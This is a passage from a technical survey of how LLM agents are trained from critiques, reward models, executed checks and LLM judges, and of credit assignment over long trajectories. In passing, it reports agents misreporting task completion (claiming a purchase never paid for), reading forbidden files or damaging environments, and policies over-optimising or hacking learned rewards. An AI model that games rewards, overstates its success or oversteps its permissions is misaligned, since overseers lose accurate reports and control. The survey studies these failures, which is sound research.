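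Critique-GRPO generates revisions only when every first attempt in a group fails. It adds some of these revisions to the group, preferring correct ones, and uses the mean reward of the whole group as the baseline. If one correct revision joins eight failures, the mean reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the eight failures alone. As in RLTF, the update makes the revision more likely in response to the original question. The method also gives extra weight to tokens in the revision that currently have low probability under the policy.

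Averaged over eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.1% with Critique-GRPO and 42.7% with Dr. GRPO. Qwen3-8B scored 68.3% with Critique-GRPO and 64.5% with Dr. GRPO. It scored 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so a stronger critic added only 0.2 percentage points for that model.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the critiques. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding one random revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. Giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1, but about 2.2 of those points came from one 40-question exam, where the model got seven more questions right. The extra weight applies only to revisions, so this gain depends on having critiques, but I wouldn't read much into its exact size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested only single answers.

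### Do explanations add anything to corrections?

A revision shows what to do, while a critique explains what was wrong. RLTF and Critique-GRPO don't fully separate the effects of the two, because their revisions depend on the critiques. The earlier *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training on GPT-4o's critiques of flawed mathematics answers beat imitating correct answers by 4–10%. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with agents.

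Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT) is supervised training, with no reward in the loss. The student agent makes 16 attempts at each task, and an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every turn. For each mistake, the expert writes a one-sentence critique and a corrected action. The student then learns to reproduce both. It also learns to repeat its own correct turns, which get a tenth of the weight in the loss.

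Zeng and colleagues trained on the same attempts and the same expert comments in four ways. For the faulty edit in turn 3 of the date-parser attempt, they would work as follows:

- *Corrected action* removes the faulty edit from the history and trains the student to write the right one.
- *Correction after the mistake* leaves the faulty edit in, adds a message that it was wrong, and trains only on the right edit.
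- *Critique only* uses the same history but trains only on the explanation.
- *Full CAFT* trains on the explanation followed by the right edit.

The agents worked on airline and retail customer service in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on WebShop. In the test, no critic or extra message interrupted them. Success rates in percent were:

| Student | Task | Untrained | Corrected action | Correction after the mistake | Critique only | Full CAFT |
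|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | τ²-bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | τ²-bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | τ²-bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
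| Gemma 4 31B | τ²-bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

Full CAFT beat training on corrected actions in all eight cases, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every case, by 5.0 points on average. Without one case, Nemotron on WebShop, the average gains fall to 5.6 and 3.1 points.

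This is the best evidence so far that explanations add to the benefit of corrections, and it is surprising that agents act better after learning only to describe their mistakes. Zeng and colleagues do not establish why, but a critique often implies the correction, as in "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color." On WebShop, a one-sentence critique is also longer than a corrected click, so it may have more influence on the weights. A comparison with targets of equal length would help test this.

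#### What the critic has to know

The expert saw privileged information, including the reference actions and the grading criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information on τ²-bench, the success rates of the three smaller students fell by 7.5 points on average. Gemma 4 E2B fell from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below its score after training on informed corrections without any critiques. Replacing the detailed reviewing instructions with minimal ones lowered success rates by less than 3 points on average. The expert tended to mark too many steps as wrong unless it was told to consider whether each step mattered to the outcome.

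Gemma 4 31B improved by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop when it reviewed its own attempts. The critic therefore doesn't have to be a stronger model, at least if it has more information about the task than the agent had.

More information in training isn't always better, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues found when they put full demonstrations in the teacher's prompt. *What and When to Distill* (2026) compared five sources of feedback for agents and found that comments grounded in the situation and relevant to the action worked better than longer or more privileged context. These results are consistent with CAFT's if the critic gets the privileged information and the agent learns only from a short comment on its own turn.

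#### Imitating the expert

Zeng and colleagues also trained the smaller students to imitate the expert's complete trajectories. On WebShop, their success rates fell to between 15.0% and 19.1%, lower than any untrained student's, although the expert succeeded 53.1% of the time. The students copied the expert's searching but did not learn to stop, so they kept looking for products until they ran out of turns.

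Imitation did much better on τ²-bench, where it beat CAFT by 3.8 points for Gemma 4 E2B and 1.7 for E4B but trailed it by 7.0 for Nemotron. Training on an equal mixture of expert trajectories and CAFT data raised E4B to 60.1%, higher than with either alone, but Nemotron did worse with the mixture than with CAFT alone.

#### CAFT before reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT as a starting point for reinforcement learning by running 300 steps of GRPO on Nemotron with τ²-bench tasks. On held-out tasks, the run that started from CAFT finished about 5 points ahead of both the run that started from the untrained model and the run that started from expert imitation. It took about 60 steps to match the best result of the run from the untrained model. Starting from expert imitation gave higher rewards on the training tasks than starting from the untrained model, but no benefit on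 held-out tasks. These results are promising but cover only one model and one benchmark.

### Predicting what will happen next

CAFT's critic reviews a past attempt using the reference solution. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict how an attempt will unfold, without a reference solution. Their agent and critic are the same language model with different prompts.

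The method resembles learning a value model, except that the prediction is a short description of the future. After the agent acts and receives the next observation, the model describes what is likely to follow and combines that description with the observation. Training moves the model's earlier prediction towards this combined text. Each update needs only one recorded step, so the trainer can reuse old data.

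The critic uses the predicted future to judge the action and explain that judgment. The model then rewrites the action and is trained to produce the rewritten version without the critique in the prompt. The model therefore learns by imitating its own revisions, with no policy gradient.

In one τ-bench conversation, a customer asks for a couple of exchanges, but the rules allow only one modification to an order. When the agent is about to change the first item, the critic predicts that a later change will fail. In the revised action, the agent first asks the customer about any other changes. A single reward at the end of the conversation would not have identified the problem with the original action.

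Hong, Liu and colleagues trained on 20 Questions and the retail part of τ-bench, and also tested the retail-trained agents on airline tasks. The results, in percent, are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Hard MATH problems | 20 Questions | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
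| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Language Actor-Critic | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B | GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | Natural Language Actor-Critic | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The method did best on tasks with several turns. Single-answer mathematics has no later turns to predict, and the method scored slightly below PPO there with the larger model. Its lead over the better of PPO and GRPO on retail tasks also shrank with the larger model, from 10 points to 4.

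The predictions themselves seem to matter. When Hong, Liu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model four actual rollouts to read instead of predicted futures, its retail success rate was only 24%. The approach depends on the model's ability to foresee consequences, such as the date parser crashing when a user gives it an empty string. Hong, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions and revisions can fail on very complex tasks, and that they limited the training data to keep the model from forgetting other skills.

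### Larger models and longer tasks

None of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the benefits were often smaller for larger models. On τ²-bench, full CAFT's lead over training on corrected actions was 10.7 points for Gemma 4 E2B and 2.7 for the 31-billion-parameter model. But the larger model was its own critic, so the smaller gain could also reflect the lack of a stronger teacher. More rounds of training don't reliably help. A second round of CAFT raised Nemotron's WebShop score from 58.9% to 69.8% but lowered the 31-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score from 69.4% to 65.4%.

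The tasks were also short. RLTF allowed one revision, WebShop attempts ended after 30 actions, and the τ²-bench evaluation stopped after 40 agent turns. Reviewing every turn takes more work as attempts get longer. With 16 attempts per task, CAFT needs up to 640 expert reviews for a 40-turn task and up to 3,200 for a 200-turn one, and the history to read grows with each turn. Song, Chen and colleagues expect that long exchanges of feedback would need summaries to fit into the model's context, and a summary can leave out the mistake the critique was about.

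## How do these signals compare with a reward model trained on human preferences?

Developers could train a reward model on people's comparisons of agents' trajectories, as RLHF does with single answers. The reward model would reward qualities that no test measures, such as tone and helpfulness. But people find long trajectories hard to compare, and current reward models score them inaccurately.

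The table compares such a model with the other signals an agent can learn from.

| | Preference reward model | Executed check | Critic's score | Critique used as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is based on | The text of the trajectory | The final state, such as files or a database | The trajectory, often with the outcome or a reference solution | The same as a critic's score |
| What one label can tell | Which of two attempts a person prefers | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | How good an attempt or a turn was | What went wrong, where, and how to fix it |
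| Where it lands | The whole attempt | Usually the whole attempt | An attempt, a turn or a phrase | Single tokens, or a revised attempt |
| Main cost | Human comparisons | Building and running environments and tests | Calls to a critic with long inputs | Critic calls, plus rescoring or revising the attempt |
| Tasks covered | Those people can compare | Those with a checkable result | Those a model can judge | Those where the policy can also use the advice |
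| Typical failure | Favours style or effort; errs on unfamiliar attempts | Misses untested faults; rejects valid solutions | Accepts false claims of success; flags sound turns | Wrong or vague advice |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, points out that an executed check returns the same score every time and needs no second model. A program can compare two numbers with almost no computation, but a coding agent's tests need a sandbox and may take minutes, so the guide's description of executed checks as nearly free doesn't always hold. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a language model as the judge when rerunning the check would be too expensive or unsafe.

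### How much information is in a label?

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $p = 0.5$. For an agent that repairs the date parser a quarter of the time, the result carries 0.81 bits, and at a 5% success rate it carries 0.29, because a failure was almost certain anyway.

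A human preference between two attempts also carries at most one bit, and the person has to read both. The reward model's scores may have many decimal places, but the model can score an attempt using only what it learned from those comparisons and its earlier training.

A critique can give the trainer much more information. Suppose exactly one of 64 turns is bad, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. A critic that always identifies it provides $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. If the critic is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks another turn at random, its choice provides about 4.1 bits. At 30% accuracy, this falls to 0.9 bits. An explanation of the mistake can add more, but much of a critique's text is phrasing that doesn't help the trainer.

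The update also has to use the information in the critique, and most of that information is lost if the trainer reduces the critique to one score. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods on a "compression spectrum", from methods that keep the full critique to preference training, which reduces a judgement to a single number.

The one-bit limit applies only to the result, and the attempts also contain information. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO, their self-distillation method, in environments that returned only a score, using successful attempts as the only feedback on failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and single tool calls, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO also had successful attempts to learn from, but it used only their rewards to judge the failed ones.

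### Why human comparisons fit agents poorly

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step of agents' attempts at 305 desktop-computer tasks. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and the project took more than 5,000 person-hours. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. Comparing two attempts at each of 33,000 desktop tasks would take 330,000 hours, assuming five hours per attempt.

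Choosing the better of two attempts takes less work than labelling every step, so the real figure would be lower. But people who read less closely may miss the step that mattered. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether web agents had succeeded, then showed them an automated verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures the annotators had missed.

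A preference also applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show whether the rater chose that attempt for its edit to the date parser or for its changelog entry.

A reward model trained on conversations has seen few test logs or web pages, and an agent that improves during training reaches situations missing from the original comparisons. *SWE-RM* gives an idea of how much data a model needs to score coding attempts, though its reward model learned from test results, not human preferences. Versions of this model picked the best of several attempts at each task. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, performance could fall as the number of attempts grew, because a larger set was more likely to include an unfamiliar bad attempt with a high score. With more than 20,000 examples, performance generally improved.

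The length of the attempts is a practical obstacle too. In that study, a model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the coding attempts, while one with a limit of 128,000 could score 99.5%.

### Tone, helpfulness and taste

A database check can confirm that a customer-service agent issued the right refund, but it can't measure whether the agent was polite or explained the delay clearly, which people can judge.

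Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared a preference reward model with an answer checker on single answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts per run with the same PPO settings, and changed only the prompts and the reward. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. All scores are in percent:

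| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

The reward model almost matched the checker in mathematics, even though it never saw the correct answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise some correct reasoning. For conversation, training on chat prompts with the reward model worked far better than any training with a checker alone.

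The conversations were judged by language models, which may share some of the reward model's biases. But after a correction for answer length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with the checker, so length and formatting don't explain all of its advantage.

Yin and colleagues note that production systems often combine the two kinds of reward. In their own mixed run, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's scale. In agent training, a judge may replace the preference model, as when MiniMax checks how applications look.

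### How well do models score whole trajectories?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. A second expert labelled some of the attempts, and the two experts agreed on whether an attempt had succeeded 89.3% of the time. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it marked as successful had failed.

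The benchmarks' scripted checks had higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9% of the successful attempts. In one case, the script rejected a full sentence containing the correct answer, Acadia National Park, because it accepted only those exact words.

Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims as true. In one case, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put the right box in the cart but never paid, and the judge described the cereal as purchased. Giving a judge more information didn't reliably help. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, adding a text description of the page's structure to the screenshot lowered precision from 64.5% to 62.1%.

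Executed checks have the opposite weakness, since they usually don't measure how the agent reached its result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in which checks of the final database state gave credit to attempts that broke the required procedure or did nothing.

#### Better verifiers

Rosset and colleagues designed their verifier to rely less on the agent's account. It writes its criteria from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. It also checks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty. It scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome, so an agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it can get full marks for conduct even though the task failed.

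On 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, the verifier accepted 8% of the failed attempts, while two older verifiers, WebJudge and WebVoyager's, accepted 40% and 60%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 between pairs of annotators.

The older verifiers still accepted more than a quarter of failed attempts when Rosset and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.2, the same model the new verifier uses, so most of the improvement seems to come from the new verifier's design. But the new verifier rejected 31% of successful attempts, more than either older verifier did with its original model. In training, those errors would discourage the agent from repeating what had worked.

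The human labels are not always reliable either. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. For example, a user who asked for a restaurant booking through one website may or may not accept the same booking through another.

#### Narrow questions are easier

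Judges do better on specific questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on whether coding agents had read forbidden files or damaged their environment. Agreement was weaker on whether the agents had followed all their instructions, a question that requires tracking every action in a long log.

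The desktop tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* show a similar pattern. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was nearly as good as people at recognising when an agent had completed a subgoal (an F1 score of 94.3, compared with 97.6), but much worse at recognising whether a step had made progress towards one (74.7, compared with 94.1). This matters for training because most turns don't complete a subgoal, so a turn-level reward depends on judging progress. Still, judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, far less than thousands of hours of human work.

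A larger judge isn't always better. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone-agent benchmark, the full-sized GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than any other judge tested because it rejected too many attempts.

#### Preference reward models on trajectories

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary reward models and language-model judges on a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories. Each model had to pick the better trajectory in each pair. The best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, was right 69.2% of the time and the best judge 70.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

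Ordinary reward models did as well as the best judges at assessing recovery from errors, where tool outputs give explicit clues. They scored 49% to 59% at judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, while GPT-5 scored 84.8%. The refusal category has only 51 pairs, so its exact figures are uncertain.

The reward models often rewarded effort. They scored agents that made unnecessary tool calls above agents that answered directly, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request mid-task, the models also gave higher scores to agents that completed the original plan.

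Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and several models did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens. Few pairs can be that long, because no single trajectory in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Half the attempts have nine turns or fewer, which is short compared with real coding tasks. A panel of language models chose the reference labels, although a human audit of 291 pairs found substantial agreement.

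### Which signal trains the better agent?

No published study appears to have compared a human-preference reward model, executed checks and written critiques by training the same agent on the same tasks with each. The closest comparisons use other kinds of learned reward.

*SWE-RM* trains a coding agent with tests alone, with a reward model alone, and with both. The reward model reads an attempt and outputs the probability that it resolved the issue. The combined reward is that probability, with 1 added if the tests pass and 0.5 subtracted if the agent didn't finish. An attempt that passes the tests therefore can't score below one that fails them, and the reward model mostly ranks attempts with the same test result.

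On the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 54.8% when trained with the combined reward and 51.8% when trained with tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. With the reward model alone, it improved faster at first but finished with a lower score than the combined version. On four other benchmarks, the agents trained with the reward model alone and with tests alone scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

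A reward model can be good at choosing the best attempt and still be bad for training. The developers compared two models that gave almost the same improvement when used to pick the best of several attempts. Training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The worse model often gave successful and failed attempts similar scores, and its predicted probabilities of success matched actual success rates poorly. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all attempts, so these errors affect every update. Pairwise accuracy, the measure in Wang, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, would not detect errors in the size of the scores.

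*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for executed tests. An agent that initially solved 4% of coding tasks reached 22% when its reward was the share of existing tests passed. It reached 7.2% with tests written by a small language model and 9.3% with tests written by GPT-4.1. When the agent was rewarded only for passing all the existing tests, it reached 4.2%, probably because most groups of attempts contained no success.

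The model-based rewards in that experiment came from generated tests, so the result doesn't show how a preference reward model would perform. The result is also compatible with *SWE-RM*, where all-or-nothing tests worked much better, because the agent there had more prior training and succeeded often enough for such tests to be useful.

### When the policy outgrows the reward model

The longer a policy trains against a learned reward, the more it can exploit the reward model's errors. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this *over-optimisation* by using one fixed reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised answers against those models. As the policy's divergence $K$ from its starting point grew, its score from the fixed model rose at first, roughly with the square root of $K$, and then fell.

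The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern with DPO and with methods that only select the highest-scoring answer. The decline can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In a simplified model, the gain $\Delta$ in true reward over the starting policy has an upper limit:

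$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Choosing the best of $n$ random answers improves the reward by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and moves the policy by about $\log n$. The data also limits the choice, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. If a share $p$ of possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, about $2pM$ of the covered answers are relevant to it.

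More comparisons therefore raise the limit very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 21%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm in the formula, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judgement, along with smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted square-root form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They selected or reweighted single answers and did not use reinforcement learning.

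If the law also held for agents, which the study didn't test, a policy could change very little per token over a long trajectory. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the logarithm is 13.3. That allows a divergence of about 0.027 per token over a 500-token answer, but only 0.00027 per token over 50,000 tokens written by an agent. A policy could stay within that limit by changing a few important decisions and leaving the other tokens unchanged.

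## Why does credit assignment fail on long trajectories?

An outcome reward has to guide every turn in an attempt, and the number of turns depends on the task. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
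| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

*KLong* (2026) trains agents on still longer tasks, which can take more than 12 hours. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's *horizon* as the number of sequential steps it requires, which is separate from the number of tokens a model can read at once. A larger context window lets a model read more turns, but it doesn't show which of them affected the outcome.

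### Noise from turns that made no difference

A simple model shows how irrelevant turns add noise. Suppose an agent independently chooses between two equally likely options at each of $T$ turns, and the attempt succeeds if and only if it picks the right option at turn $k$. Let $x_t = \pm 1$ represent the choice at turn $t$, with $x_k = +1$ for the right option. Half of all attempts succeed, so the advantage is $\hat{A} = R - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_k$.

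The policy gradient moves the policy towards the options it chose, in proportion to the advantage. The push towards option $+1$ at turn $t$ is therefore proportional to

$$\hat{A}\,x_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_k x_t.$$

At turn $k$ this is always $+\tfrac{1}{2}$. At every other turn it is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ at random. Averaging over $n$ attempts leaves the push at turn $k$ unchanged and reduces the variance at each other turn to $1/(4n)$. Because the choices are independent, these variances add up, so

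$$\frac{\text{signal}^2}{\text{noise variance}} = \frac{1/4}{(T-1)/(4n)} = \frac{n}{T-1}.$$

The number of attempts needed for the signal to match the noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns, from nine attempts with 10 turns to 99 with 100. The noise falls on other turns, but it still matters because the same weights control the agent's behaviour at every turn.

Zhang uses a similar argument to estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. Later in the same survey, he rightly warns that length alone doesn't determine how much worse the ratio gets. The factor of 100 depends on the assumptions, and real agents are nearly certain about most routine steps. If the agent picks an option with probability $p$, that choice contributes noise proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 at 99%.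 Ninety-nine routine turns at 99% therefore add about as much noise as four even choices. Correlated choices can increase the noise. If an agent that skips a test early also tends to skip later ones, the updates from those turns point the same way and average out more slowly.

The effect of length also varies across benchmarks in experiments. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained agents with GRPO under fixed limits on the number of turns. Longer limits helped on AppWorld, where tasks span several simulated apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

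In the simple model, nothing after turn $k$ can change the result, but in a real task a later mistake can ruin an attempt that had gone well. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads GRPO to assign conflicting advantages to the same action, by comparing identical actions in identical states across different attempts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. Less than 20% of the gradient remained after the opposing contributions cancelled.

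Some of that cancellation is desirable, since the pushes on an action that makes no difference should cancel. But cancellation takes many attempts, and with too few, a useful action may get a net push in the wrong direction. The trained agent succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to credit assignment.

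GRPO's baseline also adds noise. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the group average estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, but GRPO applies it to every turn. Suppose a search agent starts with a 50% chance of success, and a failed search reduces that to 10%. After the failed search, a baseline of 0.1 would give an average squared advantage of 0.09. GRPO's baseline of 0.5 gives 0.25, which is worse than the 0.10 with no baseline.

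Jiang, Li and colleagues measured the mismatch by grouping search attempts with identical observations and estimating the chance of success from each point. The gap between that chance and GRPO's fixed baseline tended to grow as they allowed more turns. In their experiments, PPO, whose value model updates the baseline during the attempt, remained stable on longer tasks where GRPO collapsed. PPO learned more slowly because its value model needed training first.

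### Groups with no signal

Suppose a task takes 50 turns, each turn succeeds independently with the same probability, and a single error ruins the attempt. At 90% per turn, about 0.5% of attempts succeed ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$). About 96% of groups of eight attempts contain only failures, so their rewards provide no training signal for GRPO. At 98% per turn, 36% of attempts succeed, and in only about 3% of groups do the attempts all succeed or all fail. If the task grows to 100 turns at 98% per turn, the success rate falls to 13% and the share of such groups rises to 32%.

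Real agents can often recover from errors, so these figures overstate the problem. They still show how a modest improvement in reliability can turn a task that provides almost no signal into a useful one.

Groups of failures are a bigger problem than groups of successes. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out that a group of successes already contains the behaviour the trainer wants, while a group of failures has no successful attempt to reinforce. Comparing individual steps doesn't solve this if the final outcome is the only reward, because every step in a group of failures then has a return of zero, however the trainer groups the steps (*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, 2026).

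Across training checkpoints, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't establish that the missing signal on those problems caused the poor performance, because a weaker model will also fail more problems.

A binary reward ignores partial progress, which was common in the ALFWorld experiments. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task. Fewer than 27% succeeded. GRPO gives a failed attempt a negative advantage if another in its group succeeds, so Wang, Yan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that more than 73% of attempts provided no learning signal. But GRPO gives the same negative advantage to an agent that heated the right object and put it in the wrong place as to one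 that never found the object.

Long attempts can also end before the agent gives an answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that when an attempt runs out of context, the policy gets no feedback on its answer. An agent may search well and still produce nothing a checker can grade.

### When the record can't settle the question

Running more attempts reduces noise, but it may not help if the record omits something that affected both the agent's choice and the result. Zhang proves that in this case the text history, the action and the outcome can be insufficient to determine even whether the action helped or hurt.

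Suppose a desktop agent sees screenshots, but the trainer keeps only a text log. A warning appears on screen in half of the attempts. The agent restarts the program whenever it sees the warning and continues otherwise, and it always succeeds. Two explanations fit the log equally well:

| | Restart, warning | Restart, no warning | Continue, warning | Continue, no warning | Average effect of restarting |
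|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | +0.5 |
| Second explanation | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds | −0.5 |

Under the first explanation, restarting always works and continuing works only half the time. Under the second, continuing always works and restarting works only half the time. The log contains only restarts with a warning and continuations without one, which succeed under both explanations. More attempts by the same agent would only add more of these cases. A critic that reads this log could write a convincing account of why restarting was right, but the log contains no evidence for it.

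The proof requires the hidden fact to influence the action. If the log contains everything the policy saw, and the policy samples its next action at random, then chance decides which action follows a given history. Comparing the average outcomes of two actions from the same history is therefore a fair experiment, even if the environment contains hidden files or tests. But that history has to occur many times with each action, and a 50-turn history with thousands of tokens of tool output may occur only once.

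Zhang also proves a positive result. A trainer can restore the state before a turn, run the original action $a$ in one copy and an alternative $a'$ in another, and let the agent finish both. With the restored state $z$, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\right],$$

provided that both branches use the same continuing policy, turn limit, verifier and treatment of random events. For the date parser, the trainer could save the sandbox after turn 2 and continue from both the faulty edit and the correct one. If 10% of the continuations succeed after the faulty edit and 90% after the correct one, the edit's estimated effect is −0.8.

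That number depends on how the agent behaves after the edit and on which alternative action the edit is compared with. An agent that always runs the full test suite before submitting might notice the bug and repair it, so the edit's effect would be closer to zero. The edit might have no effect at all compared with another faulty edit.

Restoring the state requires restoring the sandbox as well as the conversation. If files in the sandbox have changed since turn 2, the two branches don't start from the state in which the agent made its choice. Even without an external environment, running the model on the same text again may not reproduce its internal state exactly. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance.

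### Luck and missing information

The outcome of an attempt doesn't always reflect the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose the date parser's hidden tests require "3/5/26" to mean 3 May, but nothing in the issue or the repository indicates whether the day or the month comes first, so the agent has to guess. If the agent guesses correctly in only one attempt, and also skips the visible tests in that attempt, GRPO reinforces skipping tests along with the lucky guess.

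Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from errors caused by missing information and from exploration. An agent that has the documentation and still calls the wrong function has made a bad decision. If the documentation isn't available anywhere, the same call may have been a reasonable guess. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant may still have been reasonable exploration. Most credit-assignment methods score these actions by the outcome, without accounting for the information available to the agent.

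A single group has too few attempts for luck to average out. Suppose two actions from the same state each lead to success half the time, and one appears once in the group while the other appears seven times. The rare action has a 50% chance of a perfect record, compared with less than 1% for the common one. A trainer that compares their averages will often score the rare action higher.

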